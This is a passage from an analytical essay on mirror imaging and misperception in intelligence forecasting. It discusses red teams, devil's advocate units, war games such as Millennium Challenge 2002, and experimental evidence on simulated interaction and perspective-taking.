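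O'Neill considered the objection that Trump had faced real uncertainty and made a defensible choice. He replied that most senior security officials had rejected regime change outright. That is a good answer, but it rests on leaked accounts of private meetings, and officials have an obvious reason to tell reporters that they doubted a war that went badly. RUSI also reports that the CIA thought hard-liners might replace Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but did not treat any outcome as certain. The two accounts are compatible, since officials could think the plan unrealistic without knowing who would govern Iran next.

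Other critics still blame the agencies. *The Intelligence Community Fails on Iran*, published by the Middle East Forum, a think tank that favors a hard line on Tehran, attacks the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate, which found that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program. The paper argues that analysts reached this finding by changing a definition so that enriching uranium beyond civilian needs no longer counted as a sign of military intent, and that they had no intercepted calls to support it. But *The Washington Post* reported in December 2007 that intercepted calls between Iranian commanders had contributed to the finding. Even a mistake in 2007 would not show that the warnings of 2026 were wrong.

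### Expecting an alien mind

Analysts who try hard to avoid mirror imaging may exaggerate a rival's differences instead. Jack Snyder introduced the idea of strategic culture in 1977. According to Echevarria, he offered it as a counterweight to theories in which all strategists think alike, but by 1990 he was complaining that others were misusing it to predict behavior and justify particular defense policies.

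Alastair Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995) tested the idea on China, which Western writers had often described as reluctant to use force. Johnston studied old Chinese military texts and the Ming dynasty's policy toward the Mongols. He found that officials praised Confucian ideals of restraint but generally preferred to attack when they were strong enough. Their approach was closer to Western power politics than those ideals suggested, so someone who had read only the ideals would have badly misjudged what the Ming would do.

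Johnston also objected that earlier scholars had defined strategic culture to include a country's behavior, so that whatever the country did confirmed the theory. One of those scholars, Colin Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, admitted that some of the early work had come close to circular reasoning and that one country might have several strategic cultures. But he thought that Johnston's attempt to separate culture from behavior was like a doctor treating body and mind as unrelated. Gray's approach may help a historian understand a decision, but Johnston's objection is stronger when it comes to forecasting, which requires a theory that rules out some of the things a rival might do.

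Patrick Porter's *Military Orientalism* examined how Westerners have imagined Eastern ways of war. As Echevarria summarizes it, Porter warned that a belief in difference may matter more than the difference itself. Rivals also change their customs when it suits them. The Taliban banned pictures of living things when they first ruled Afghanistan, but later made propaganda videos to help win the country back.

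Exaggerating a rival's hostility is a related error. In his 1968 article, Jervis suggested that governments overestimate others' hostility more often than their friendliness. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and treating a doubtful case as hostile can seem the safe choice. The error also arises because people who know they mean no harm find it hard to believe that anyone fears them, which is itself a form of mirror imaging.

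The Korean War shows how one error can lead to the other. As American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would not intervene to defend itself, because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders still thought it had no reason to be afraid. According to Jervis, they concluded that only unremitting hostility could explain the intervention.

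Governments also tend to see their rivals as more unified than they are. Officials know about the quarrels and accidents behind their own policies but see only the results of a rival's. During a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, American and German agents on the islands behaved more provocatively than their governments wanted. Each government tended to assume that the other's agents were following orders, and grew more suspicious. Team B made a similar mistake when it saw a single plan behind a Soviet buildup that arms factories had partly driven.

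Twenty years after his first article, Jervis tentatively concluded that leaders more often fail to consider the pressures on a rival, including those they create themselves, than assume that others are just like them. If so, mirror imaging is not the most common mistake of this kind. But he relied on examples rather than a count, and scholars select cases because misperception occurred, much as investigators select cases because something failed.

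### What leaders and agencies look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines what evidence governments use to judge a rival's long-term intentions, based on British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. In a 2013 article on the same cases, she drew on more than 30,000 documents and on interviews with former officials. She checked whether officials changed their minds when a particular indicator changed, such as the size of the rival's forces or its actions abroad, and whether they gave that indicator as their reason.

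She found that leaders relied mainly on their existing beliefs and on vivid personal impressions. In February 1978 Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him a table that sorted Soviet behavior into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military strength. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter decided that Moscow was expansionist, partly because he thought that Leonid Brezhnev, whom he had met that June, had betrayed his trust. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who had always taken a milder view, considered the invasion an aberration.

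Intelligence agencies assessed rivals' intentions mostly from evidence of military strength. In the late 1930s the British chiefs of staff repeatedly judged that Germany was unlikely to risk war with Britain because Germany was not ready. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. Israel reasoned similarly about Egypt in 1973. An article in War on the Rocks defends the agencies' general preference for such evidence on the grounds that leaders often bluff or lie and analysts have limited time.

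These findings fit Team B's warning about inferring intentions from weapons. But Yarhi-Milo did not test whether analysts projected their own country's purposes onto the rival, or whether anyone's judgment was correct. Her evidence on the British chiefs is also limited, because the Foreign Office was mainly responsible for political intelligence. In both American cases, she found no sign that leaders used National Intelligence Estimates to form their views of Soviet intentions. If that is typical, better estimates would change policy less than many inquiries assume.

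### Which error is the greater danger

An analyst can start by forecasting twice, once assuming that the rival thinks as we do and once assuming that it is as different as its harshest critics believe. If both forecasts predict the same action, the choice between the assumptions hardly matters. If the forecasts differ, the analyst should look for evidence that fits only one of them. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians saw German ships moving toward Norway and took this as confirmation that the Germans were trying to break out into the Atlantic. The ships' course fitted an invasion just as well, so it should not have made anyone more confident of either explanation. Jervis advised officials to decide in advance what evidence would count against their theory.

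Past surprises can also show which error an office's analysts tend to make. If a rival has repeatedly taken steps that they thought would do it too much harm, they have probably assumed it is more like them than it is. They have probably exaggerated the difference if it has repeatedly held back or compromised when they expected aggression. Professional experience can push people toward exaggerating the difference. In one experiment Jervis describes, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. He suspected that professional diplomats likewise rarely mistook an aggressor for a peaceful state but often mistook a peaceful state for an aggressor.

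The last consideration is what each error would cost. Suppose that assuming likeness makes a rival look peaceful, and let *p* be the chance that it is really planning to attack. Let *U* be the cost of being unprepared for an attack and *N* the cost of arming needlessly. Mirror imaging is then the greater danger when *pU* is more than (1 − *p*)*N*, or

*p* > *N* / (*U* + *N*).

If *U* is 100 and *N* is 30, the threshold is 23%. When assuming that a rival thinks as we do makes it look more threatening, as happened in Iraq, the two errors swap roles.

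People often set *N* too low. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, argued that the United States should build more weapons when it was unsure of Soviet intentions, because it would need them if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only have wasted money if not. Jervis thought this overlooked the chance that a frightened rival would arm in response. If that response doubled *N* to 60, the threshold would rise to about 38%. Because estimates of *p* are so uncertain, he advised governments to combine firmness with reassurance, so that their policy would not fail disastrously if they had misjudged the rival.

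## Red teams and other institutional remedies

Intelligence agencies have tried several ways to keep analysts from assuming that a rival thinks as they do. Some ask a small group to reason as the rival would, or give one officer the job of disagreeing with everyone else. Others consult outsiders, run war games, or stop forecasting intentions and prepare for whatever the rival is able to do.

These remedies can fail because the people involved do not manage to think like the rival, or because officials ignore them when they do. A team's forecast may also come true for a reason the team never considered, which makes it poor evidence of how the team will do next time. Telling these cases apart would require a full list of the team's forecasts, the reasons for each and what officials did in response. No agency is known to have published such a list, so most of the evidence consists of anecdotes,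 testimony and a few leaked or declassified papers.

### Writing as the foreign leader

The CIA's instructions for red team analysis are in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook it released in 2009. The handbook covers structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to expose errors in an analyst's reasoning. A red team works as follows:

1. A manager recruits people who know the foreign leader's personality, style of thinking and surroundings. Knowing the language is not enough. Some members should have lived in the culture, share the leader's ethnic background or have worked in a similar setting.
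2. The team separates itself from the analysts who normally cover the subject and reacts to events as the leader would.
3. Members write down the questions the leader would ask in the first person, such as how I interpret the news I am getting, what worries me personally and whose opinion I want.
4. They draft papers in which the leader makes a decision or receives a recommendation, often in the form of a memo to or from the leader.

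The memo has no caveats, and the team rarely clears it with other experts. It predicts one course of action instead of listing every option. The handbook says that the method takes a lot of time and fails without deep knowledge of the culture and people concerned. It also says that analysts never fully escape their own experience, and claims only that the method makes them less likely to mirror image without noticing.

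The first-person questions are probably the most useful part. In September 1962, a team writing as Khrushchev would have had to ask what he expected Kennedy to do and who had told him so, which was where the Cuba estimate went wrong. But the team would have known very little about what Khrushchev read or whom he trusted. It could easily have given him an American's understanding of America, and a memo without caveats would have hidden that this was a guess. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders respond strongly to vivid impressions, so a well-written memo might persuade a president even if it was inaccurate.

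Kent had already objected to red teams in 1964. He wrote that intelligence services had been setting up imitation enemy staffs since at least the First World War, sometimes with enemy uniforms and broken English. One service, which he did not name, created a mock Kremlin staff from its own officers and some former Communists, an exercise he thought had reached "a new high in human fatuity." The staff soon became enthusiastic Marxist debaters and gave Soviet problems "impeccable Marxist solutions" that, in his view, Stalin or Khrushchev would not have considered for a moment.

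The mock staff had learned the ideology but knew little about the men who governed the Soviet Union. Former Communists were also odd stand-ins for Khrushchev, since they had left the party and he had risen to the top of it. Agencies that recruit exiles for a red team today face the same difficulty. But Kent described only one case, and nobody can now compare the mock staff's answers with those of the regular experts, who also misjudged Khrushchev.

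A red team could partly answer Kent's objection by testing itself on past decisions. If a team writing as Khrushchev cannot work out what he did in several lesser-known disputes, using only what he knew at the time, officials have little reason to trust its memo about Cuba. The test would also show whether the team did better than ordinary analysts.

The US military uses the term more broadly. In *Red Teaming*, a US Army information booklet, it also means challenging a unit's own plans to catch groupthink, bad analogies and overlooked weaknesses. The Army created a school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train people for this work. The booklet's evidence for the method is mainly praise from Army leaders, who could find a red team helpful even if it didn't improve their predictions about the enemy.

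### The CIA's Red Cell

CIA director George Tenet set up a small unit called the Red Cell in the days after September 11, 2001. According to Big Think's *A Case Study in Strategic Empathy from Inside the CIA*, an insider's account, Tenet told its members to think as America's adversaries did and send policymakers unorthodox analysis. They tried to work out how individual terrorists hiding in Peshawar or Tora Bora were experiencing the war. Their most important instruction, and the hardest to follow, was to set aside their own point of view.

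Telling people to do this may not be enough. Krueger and Clement's students kept projecting their own opinions onto others even after reading about the false consensus effect. The Red Cell's members were more experienced and had more time, but nobody has published a test of whether they did better.

WikiLeaks released two of the unit's papers in 2010, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a teaching guide to a book by Micah Zenko, recommends them to students as models. One considered what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism." It described cases such as that of David Headley, an American who had scouted targets for the 2008 attack on Mumbai, and warned that other governments might cooperate less with Washington. The paper is a good exercise in correcting one's self-image, because Americans were used to thinking of terrorism as something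 foreigners did to them.

The other paper argued that the United States should not rely on public apathy to keep West European troops in Afghanistan. The Dutch government had collapsed over the mission the month before, so the danger was already visible. Dutch troops left that summer, but German troops stayed until 2021. Neither paper predicted an enemy's decision, and the first only explored a possibility, so they cannot show whether the Red Cell was good at thinking like an adversary.

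In The Cipher Brief's *Navigating a More Uncertain World* (2026), Robert Ovelmen, who became the Red Cell's co-chief immediately after the attacks, and other former intelligence officials drew lessons from the unit's work. They argued that the world is changing so fast and so widely that the United States can no longer "sit back and wait to be surprised." This is a reason to want such a unit, but it doesn't show that the Red Cell was usually right. Its former members know its work best, but they are also the most likely to think well of it.

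### A unit whose job is to disagree

Israel has the best-known unit of official dissenters. The Agranat Commission recommended it after the 1973 war to challenge military intelligence from within. The unit is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite seems more likely." By 2023, it had only a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

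The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that, before the Hamas attack, the unit's chief wrote two papers arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. The papers, dated September 21 and 26, went to senior decision-makers in the army and the government. He made the same argument at an annual intelligence meeting on September 26 and in front of the head of military intelligence the next day.

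This was a real attempt to see the situation as Hamas saw it, and the captured Hamas minutes partly support what he said about Saudi Arabia. But Hamas had begun planning the attack long before the events he described, so those events could explain its timing better than the decision to attack. The account comes from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, but the two papers exist and an inquiry could check them.

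The warning had no visible effect. *One Year Later* says that senior officials ignored both papers, but they may have read them and disagreed. Officials have some reason to discount someone whose job is to object. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack in any given month, and the unit warns before 90% of attacks. If it also warns in 30% of months without an attack, the chance of an attack after a warning is only about 6% (0.018/0.312). If it warns in just 5% of those months, the chance is about 27%. If it objects every month, its objections carry no information and the chance stays at 2%. Even 6% could justify a small precaution, such as keeping a few more soldiers near Gaza over a holiday.

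To use this calculation, officials would need to know how often the unit had raised false alarms, which is hard to establish. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to the Israeli military's inquiries, Hamas had come close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israel learned of this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. If the devil's advocate had given a warning before any of those dates, officials would have recorded it as a false alarm, even though Hamas had nearly invaded.

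The same inquiries blamed the whole system above all for never considering that Hamas might try a mass invasion. According to reports, the unit's chief predicted a confrontation but did not say what kind. A government that believed him might have prepared for rockets or a small raid. He seems to have understood Hamas's motives better than his colleagues did, but it is much less clear that he foresaw what Hamas would do.

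General awareness of the danger did not help either. Bar (2024) notes in *7 October* that the Israeli press was full of articles on the failure of 1973 as its fiftieth anniversary approached. Two weeks before the attack, the commander of Unit 8200 sent its members a letter warning that the same mistake could happen again.

The Agranat Commission also wanted to end military intelligence's dominance over national assessments, which it considered a main cause of the failure. Roll (2025) explains in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* that the commission proposed an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit at the foreign ministry and a new one in the Mossad. Military intelligence would then concentrate on military questions. A commission in 1963 had made similar proposals. Most of these changes did not last. Zvi Zamir, the Mossad's chief in 1973, blamed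 resistance from military intelligence and ministers who did not want the prime minister to gain more power.

Gaza is a bad example for the argument that Israel would have been safer if it had carried out the reforms. Roll points out that no single agency had the sole right to assess Gaza in 2023. Military intelligence shared the task with Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and both misread Hamas. Agencies can check one another only if they start from different assumptions, but these two held the same view as their political leaders, who had built a policy on it.

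### What happened when the enemy won a war game

In a war game, a commander plays the enemy and makes its decisions, so planners can test their ideas against an opponent who wants to win. The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live troops. The American side, called Blue, was to test new ways of fighting against Red, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red.

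Van Riper already distrusted the organizers. In an exercise the year before, according to War on the Rocks, Blue had destroyed enemy missiles without knowing where they were, because the rules assumed that future American sensors would find them. The organizers then told Congress the exercise had supported their ideas. When Van Riper complained, they promised him "a free play and honest exercise" the next time, and the general in charge said publicly that Red could win.

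Blue began by demanding Red's surrender. Van Riper expected an American attack because President Bush had just announced a policy of striking threats early, so he decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to keep Blue from intercepting them. OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* describes how he used missiles, fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft to attack a fleet of 16 American ships as it entered the Gulf. The simulation recorded the ships as sunk, which in a real war would have meant the loss of thousands of sailors and Marines.

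The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise, but restricted what Red could do. Van Riper said they told him to switch on his air-defense radars so that Blue could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in American troops. He gave up command of Red partway through. On August 12, shortly before the exercise ended, he listed the limits on Red's freedom in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which was secret at the time. He compared events with the organizers' own criteria for judging the new methods, and marked his personal opinions as subjective. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* points out that the military's review of the exercise later accepted his main complaint, acknowledging that the organizers had constrained free play in a way that ensured an American victory.

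Reviving the fleet was defensible. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made little sense for Blue to lose on the first day and do nothing for the remaining 13. Thousands of live troops were waiting to practice landings that required the ships. But these reasons for continuing do not justify treating what followed as evidence that the new methods worked. The organizers could have counted the opening battle as a defeat, then started a separate training exercise.

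Van Riper's victory is also weaker evidence about a real enemy than admirers sometimes suppose. He was an American officer who knew how American forces planned to fight. The United States invaded Iraq seven months after the exercise, and Saddam attempted nothing like Red's attack on the fleet. Iran was a closer match, since its Revolutionary Guards had attacked shipping with small boats in the 1980s. But even for Iran, the game could show only that such an attack was possible, not whether the country's leaders would choose to start a war with it.

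Luck may also have played a part. The organizers ran the opening attack only once, and the result depended on how the computer modeled the ships' defenses. If they had repeated the attack 20 times under slightly different conditions, they would have learned whether the fleet usually sank.

Van Riper's wider criticism eventually prevailed. One of the ideas the exercise tested was "effects-based operations," in which planners tried to calculate how strikes on particular targets would change an enemy's behavior. In 2008 General James Mattis, who by then led the command that ran the exercise, told it to stop using the concept. He thought the concept assumed that enemies were far more predictable than they are, and cited Israel's difficulties in Lebanon in 2006.

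### Outsiders and regional experts

After India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised US intelligence, Admiral Jeremiah recommended bringing in people who did not share the agencies' assumptions. He proposed consulting outside experts systematically, especially when a country reached a turning point such as the BJP's election victory, and including people who had spent years in the country and even Indians. He also wanted warning teams to include contrarians who would look at the same evidence, reach a different conclusion and test it against further information.

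Jeremiah expected CIA analysts to object that they had done exactly this before the tests. He replied that they had still reached the same answer as they had for the past decade. If both he and they were right, the agency had considered another view only as a formality, without anyone seriously holding it. He found only scattered signs of people who had looked at the evidence differently.

Tenet accepted Jeremiah's recommendations, but most of them are still secret, so outsiders cannot check how many he carried out. The 2002 Iraq estimate suggests that analysts did not get into the habit of challenging assumptions. In 2004 a Senate inquiry found that the agencies had not used red teams, devil's advocates or similar methods to test their belief that Iraq had banned weapons. That year Congress passed a law requiring the new Director of National Intelligence to ensure that agencies carried out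 "alternative analysis" where appropriate. A 2008 directive told analysts to seek out experts outside the government. But in 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced the closure of the office's External Research Council, which had brought in outside specialists, and accused the council of partisanship.

None of these steps came with a published comparison of estimates made with and without outside help. The Indian case is a reason for caution, since outsiders had misjudged the BJP too. Outsiders help most when they know something the agency does not, such as how BJP politicians talked among themselves. A professor who reads the same reports and mixes with the same officials may only reinforce the prevailing view. But a panel chosen for its dissenting opinions, as Team B was, can replace one shared assumption with another.

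Experts can also be hard to find. Jeremiah recalled that when the United States went into Somalia in 1992, it could find almost no one with experience of the country except Robert Oakley, a former ambassador. An agency that waits until a crisis to look for specialists may have to rely on one person's impressions.

### Judging capabilities and not intentions

The most drastic remedy is to stop relying on forecasts of what a rival wants. *Spook Heuristics* (Raymond, 2026) is a recent statement of this rule for a general audience. Because analysts tend to project their own intentions onto a rival, Raymond advises studying what its forces can do and inferring its plans from how it could best use them. If a country is quickly building amphibious assault ships, for example, analysts should work through an invasion of each country within reach and delay ranking these scenarios for as long as possible.

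Delaying the ranking is good advice, because analysts become attached to early guesses. But to infer a rival's plans from the best use of a weapon, analysts must decide what that use is, and they can easily substitute their own view for the rival's, as Team B did with the Backfire bomber. In a reply to Raymond, David Manheim added that the rule suits cases where hostile intent is already clear. With suspected terrorists, willingness is often harder to establish than ability, and investigators who neglect willingness may end up inducing suspects to do something incriminating.

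Israel's army has now adopted a version of the rule. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* describes a meeting of the Israeli military's senior commanders on October 4, 2026. Under the new policy, the army will prepare for what its enemies can do, including a surprise attack on several fronts at once, and will review its scenarios every six months. It has already more than doubled the forces assigned to readiness and reserve duties.

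An army that prepares for what it thinks an enemy can do remains exposed if it underestimates that enemy. This policy would have helped Israel in October 2023 only if it had judged Hamas's abilities correctly, and Israeli planners had expected a much smaller raid. American analysts also underrated Egypt's army in 1973.

Overestimates, such as the American forecast of Soviet missiles in 1957, are also expensive to prepare for. Even an accurate estimate leads to many needless alerts, because rivals can attack far more often than they do. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the formula at the end of the previous section implies that a year of full readiness is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1/49 of what an unprepared country would lose. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that ten years will pass without an attack, and by then a finance minister will probably question the need for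 the extra brigades.

Reservists called up for readiness duty also leave their jobs and families, and they may take later alerts less seriously, as Israel's own analysts did after the false alarm of May 1973. Israel's new policy also includes more offensive operations to stop threats before they grow, and Roll notes that the army has already acted more aggressively in Syria because it is unsure what the new government there intends. Such operations could give Syria's leaders a reason to plan an attack if they had not been planning one.

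A government can reduce these problems by using more than one model of how its rival reasons. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher, recommends this in *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* (2016) because best estimates have often been wrong. Planners then choose a strategy that does reasonably well under each model. In 2023, Israel could have kept issuing work permits and allowing Qatari money into Gaza in case Hamas wanted calm, while holding enough troops nearby to respond to an attack. To decide how many troops were enough, it would still have needed to take Hamas's attack plan seriously.

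## What experiments show about taking a rival's viewpoint

Red teams and devil's advocates depend on the idea that people can predict a rival better if they try to see the situation as the rival does. Researchers outside government have tested this idea in controlled experiments, mostly on students, couples and online volunteers. Telling people to imagine another's viewpoint improved their accuracy little or not at all. They were much more accurate when they acted out a conflict with other people or asked the person concerned.

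### Acting out a conflict

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how real disputes ended. All the forecasters worked from the same short descriptions and chose from the same lists of possible decisions. Some read about a dispute and picked the decision they thought most likely, a method Green called unaided judgment. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices. The rest acted out the dispute, a method Green later called simulated interaction.

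In a simulated interaction, each player receives one role, such as union negotiator or finance director, and adopts it before reading about the dispute. The players then form groups with one person in each role. They hold meetings, talk privately and bargain until they reach a decision or run out of time, usually within an hour. Each group's decision counts as one forecast.

Across six disputes, 28% of 207 unaided forecasts were correct, compared with 37% of 99 forecasts by game theorists and 64% of 158 simulations. Random guessing would have given 27%. The game theorists were the most accurate in only one case, which concerned a decision by the directors of a drug company. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) dropped that case because the directors and the company's customers never dealt with each other, and added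 three new ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight cases.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
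| Takeover of a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment decision at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's complaint about a pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction was more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256. Green also combined the simulations of each conflict into a single forecast, which was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. In the Dutch artists' conflict, only 4 of 14 groups chose the actual decision, but another 9 chose something close to it.

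Most people don't expect this result. Green asked 77 people who had come to hear about forecasting conflicts how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulations by novices. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival firms to learn how competitors would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed. One of the company's managers later said the exercise had "already foretold the future."

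### Why imagining a role adds so little

Green and J. Scott Armstrong also tested the usual advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. In *Role Thinking* (2011), they asked people to consider how each party to a conflict would see it and then predict the decision. The 27 naval postgraduate students they counted as experts were right in 31% of 101 forecasts, and 103 students in the second year of an organizational behavior course were right in 33% of 107. Guessing would have given 28%. With about 100 forecasts in each group, luck alone typically moves the result by about four points, so neither group clearly did better than chance. When novices acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

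One likely reason is that a decision in a conflict depends on a series of moves, each a response to the one before. A forecaster with a 75% chance of correctly predicting each of four moves has only a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of predicting them all. In a simulation, each player handles one side and reacts to what the others actually do, so nobody has to work out the whole series alone.

Holding a role also changes how people read evidence. In an experiment that Green cites, participants received identical material about a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Those who expected to represent the complainant gave different estimates from those who expected to represent the defendant. An analyst who tries to be fair to both sides may miss this bias, whereas role-players reproduce it without trying. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes.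 The simulations also used more people and often more time than the other methods.

The results suggest a change to the CIA's red team procedure, in which a group writes memos as the foreign leader would. Because nobody plays Washington, the exercise is closer to role thinking than to simulated interaction. A second team could respond as American officials, and the first could then revise its decision. In 1962, a team playing Khrushchev might have learned something if a team playing Kennedy had refused to accept the missiles. But the real Khrushchev had not run such an exercise, so analysts would have had to separate what he expected Kennedy to do from what the American players did.

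### From nurses and students to hostile governments

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers few conflicts. Hundreds of students took part, but adding more students to the nurses' dispute would not show whether the method works for a border war. Most of the data also came from one group of researchers, with earlier work by Armstrong and colleagues supplying 119 of the 158 simulations Green reported in 2002. Armstrong reported in *Role Playing* (2001) that role playing was right in 56% of 143 predictions and unaided opinion in 16% of 172, but these results do not independently confirm Green's, because Green reused much of the same data.

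Only the dispute over the Euphrates was between governments. Syria had begun filling the reservoir behind a new dam, which reduced the flow of water to Iraq, and both countries had moved troops to the border. Nine of ten student groups and six of eight game theorists correctly predicted the outcome, too small a difference to show which method was better. Because the dispute ended without war, it also cannot show whether players would have foreseen an attack, which is what intelligence agencies most need to know.

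Green could check his descriptions in ways that an intelligence agency usually can't. The main negotiators in the nurses' dispute cooperated with his research, and one of them judged the description fair and accurate. A professor who had worked at British Steel checked the description of the steel company's decision. Analysts who describe a foreign leader's situation have to rely on their own picture of it, so any mirror imaging in that picture carries over into the simulation. For example, if they write that Moscow expects a strong American response, the players will probably decide against sending the missiles abroad.

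The players' options must also include what the rival will actually do. Green's participants chose from lists that included the actual decision. If an Israeli team in 2023 had been given a list of only rocket attacks and small raids, it could not have chosen a mass invasion, however well it played Hamas.

Another difficulty is that Green disguised the cases by changing names and details. This kept participants from simply remembering the outcome, but it also removed much of what they might know about a country's history or leaders. In most of the conflicts, the students came from societies much like those of the people they played. A New Zealand student can probably rely on ordinary reactions when playing a nurse or a hospital manager, but those reactions might mislead someone playing the ruler of a one-party state, the kind of case in which mirror imaging does most harm.

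Armstrong advised choosing role-players who were somewhat similar to the people they represented. Green tried a mild version of this by making "natural leaders" chairmen and giving the financial roles to students who were good with numbers. Five of the eight matched groups predicted the steel company's decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. There were too few groups to show whether matching helps, and the test did not cover roles such as a dictator.

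Another forecasting method, called structured analogies, uses past conflicts. Forecasters list conflicts similar to the current one, rate how similar they are, and use their outcomes as the prediction. According to Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, people who used this method were right 45% of the time, which was less accurate than simulated interaction but better than unaided judgment. The method helps analysts worried about mirror imaging by directing their attention to what others have done. But they can still choose misleading comparisons, as Trump may have done when he generalized from Venezuela to Iran.

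### Less projection without more accuracy

Simulations test how well people predict the result of several parties' choices. Psychologists have also tested whether people understand one other person better when they try to adopt that person's viewpoint. In a survey described in Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), about two-thirds of 336 people expected this to improve accuracy. The researchers had also expected an improvement, and they kept trying new tasks because they could not find one.

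The first 15 experiments used standard tests of social judgment. Participants looked at faces or postures and named the emotion, decided whether smiles were genuine, or judged whether people on video were lying. Some were told to put themselves in the other person's place, while others received no special instructions. In later experiments, participants predicted the tastes and opinions of strangers, friends or romantic partners.

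Across all 25 experiments, participants who tried to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32). This difference is small compared with how much individual scores vary. The effect differed between experiments, and in one test of fake smiles the instruction to take the other person's perspective improved accuracy. The results are better evidence that the instruction has no general benefit than that it usually does harm.

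The instruction to adopt another person's viewpoint did reduce projection, especially in a simple test about a girl, Vicki, who puts a violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister then moves it to a red box. Participants know the violin has moved but Vicki doesn't, so they should expect her to look in the blue box. Those who tried to adopt her viewpoint relied less on their own knowledge. In this test, that necessarily means a better answer, because Vicki lacks that knowledge.

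Outside such tests, people can project less and still be wrong. Suppose a foreign leader will attack if the chance of success is above 40%. An analyst first assumes that the leader shares the analyst's own threshold of 60%, then tries to think like a ruthless dictator and lowers the estimate to 20%. The analyst is no longer mirror imaging, but the estimate is still wrong by 20 percentage points. Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences better by assuming they were the same as their own. In several of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, participants told to rely on their own views projected much more than those given no instructions, but were not reliably less accurate. This supports Dawes's argument that people's own views can be useful evidence about others like them.

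Imagining an opponent's view can also make people too suspicious. Eyal and colleagues describe a series of competitive negotiations in which people who considered their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. Nicholas Epley, one of the three researchers, extends this danger to countries in conflict in *Be Mindwise*, warning that taking the other side's perspective can drive the two sides further apart. A government trying to imagine its rival's plans may think of hostile plans the rival does not have.

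These experiments leave open one use for perspective-taking. A reminder to consider a rival's position could bring to mind something an official already knows about the rival but has failed to use. This may be the best argument for the first-person questions in the CIA's red team handbook.

### Asking someone who may lie

The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining another person's opinions with asking about them. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, without hearing the exact ratings.

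Predictors who chose their own strategy were off by an average of 1.46 points per statement. The average error was 1.71 for those who imagined their partner's day and 0.88 for those who asked their partner about every statement. The couples had been together for an average of ten years, so even long acquaintance did not make up for failing to ask. Asking about half the statements improved accuracy only on those statements, because the researchers had chosen opinions that were largely unrelated to one another.

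Predictors hardly noticed how much asking had helped. Those who asked about everything thought they had got 14.8 statements exactly right, but got 8.6. Those who imagined their partner's day estimated 13.5 and got about 4. A president deciding which of two analysts to trust should therefore ask how each learned what a foreign leader thinks, since their confidence may say very little about how accurate they are.

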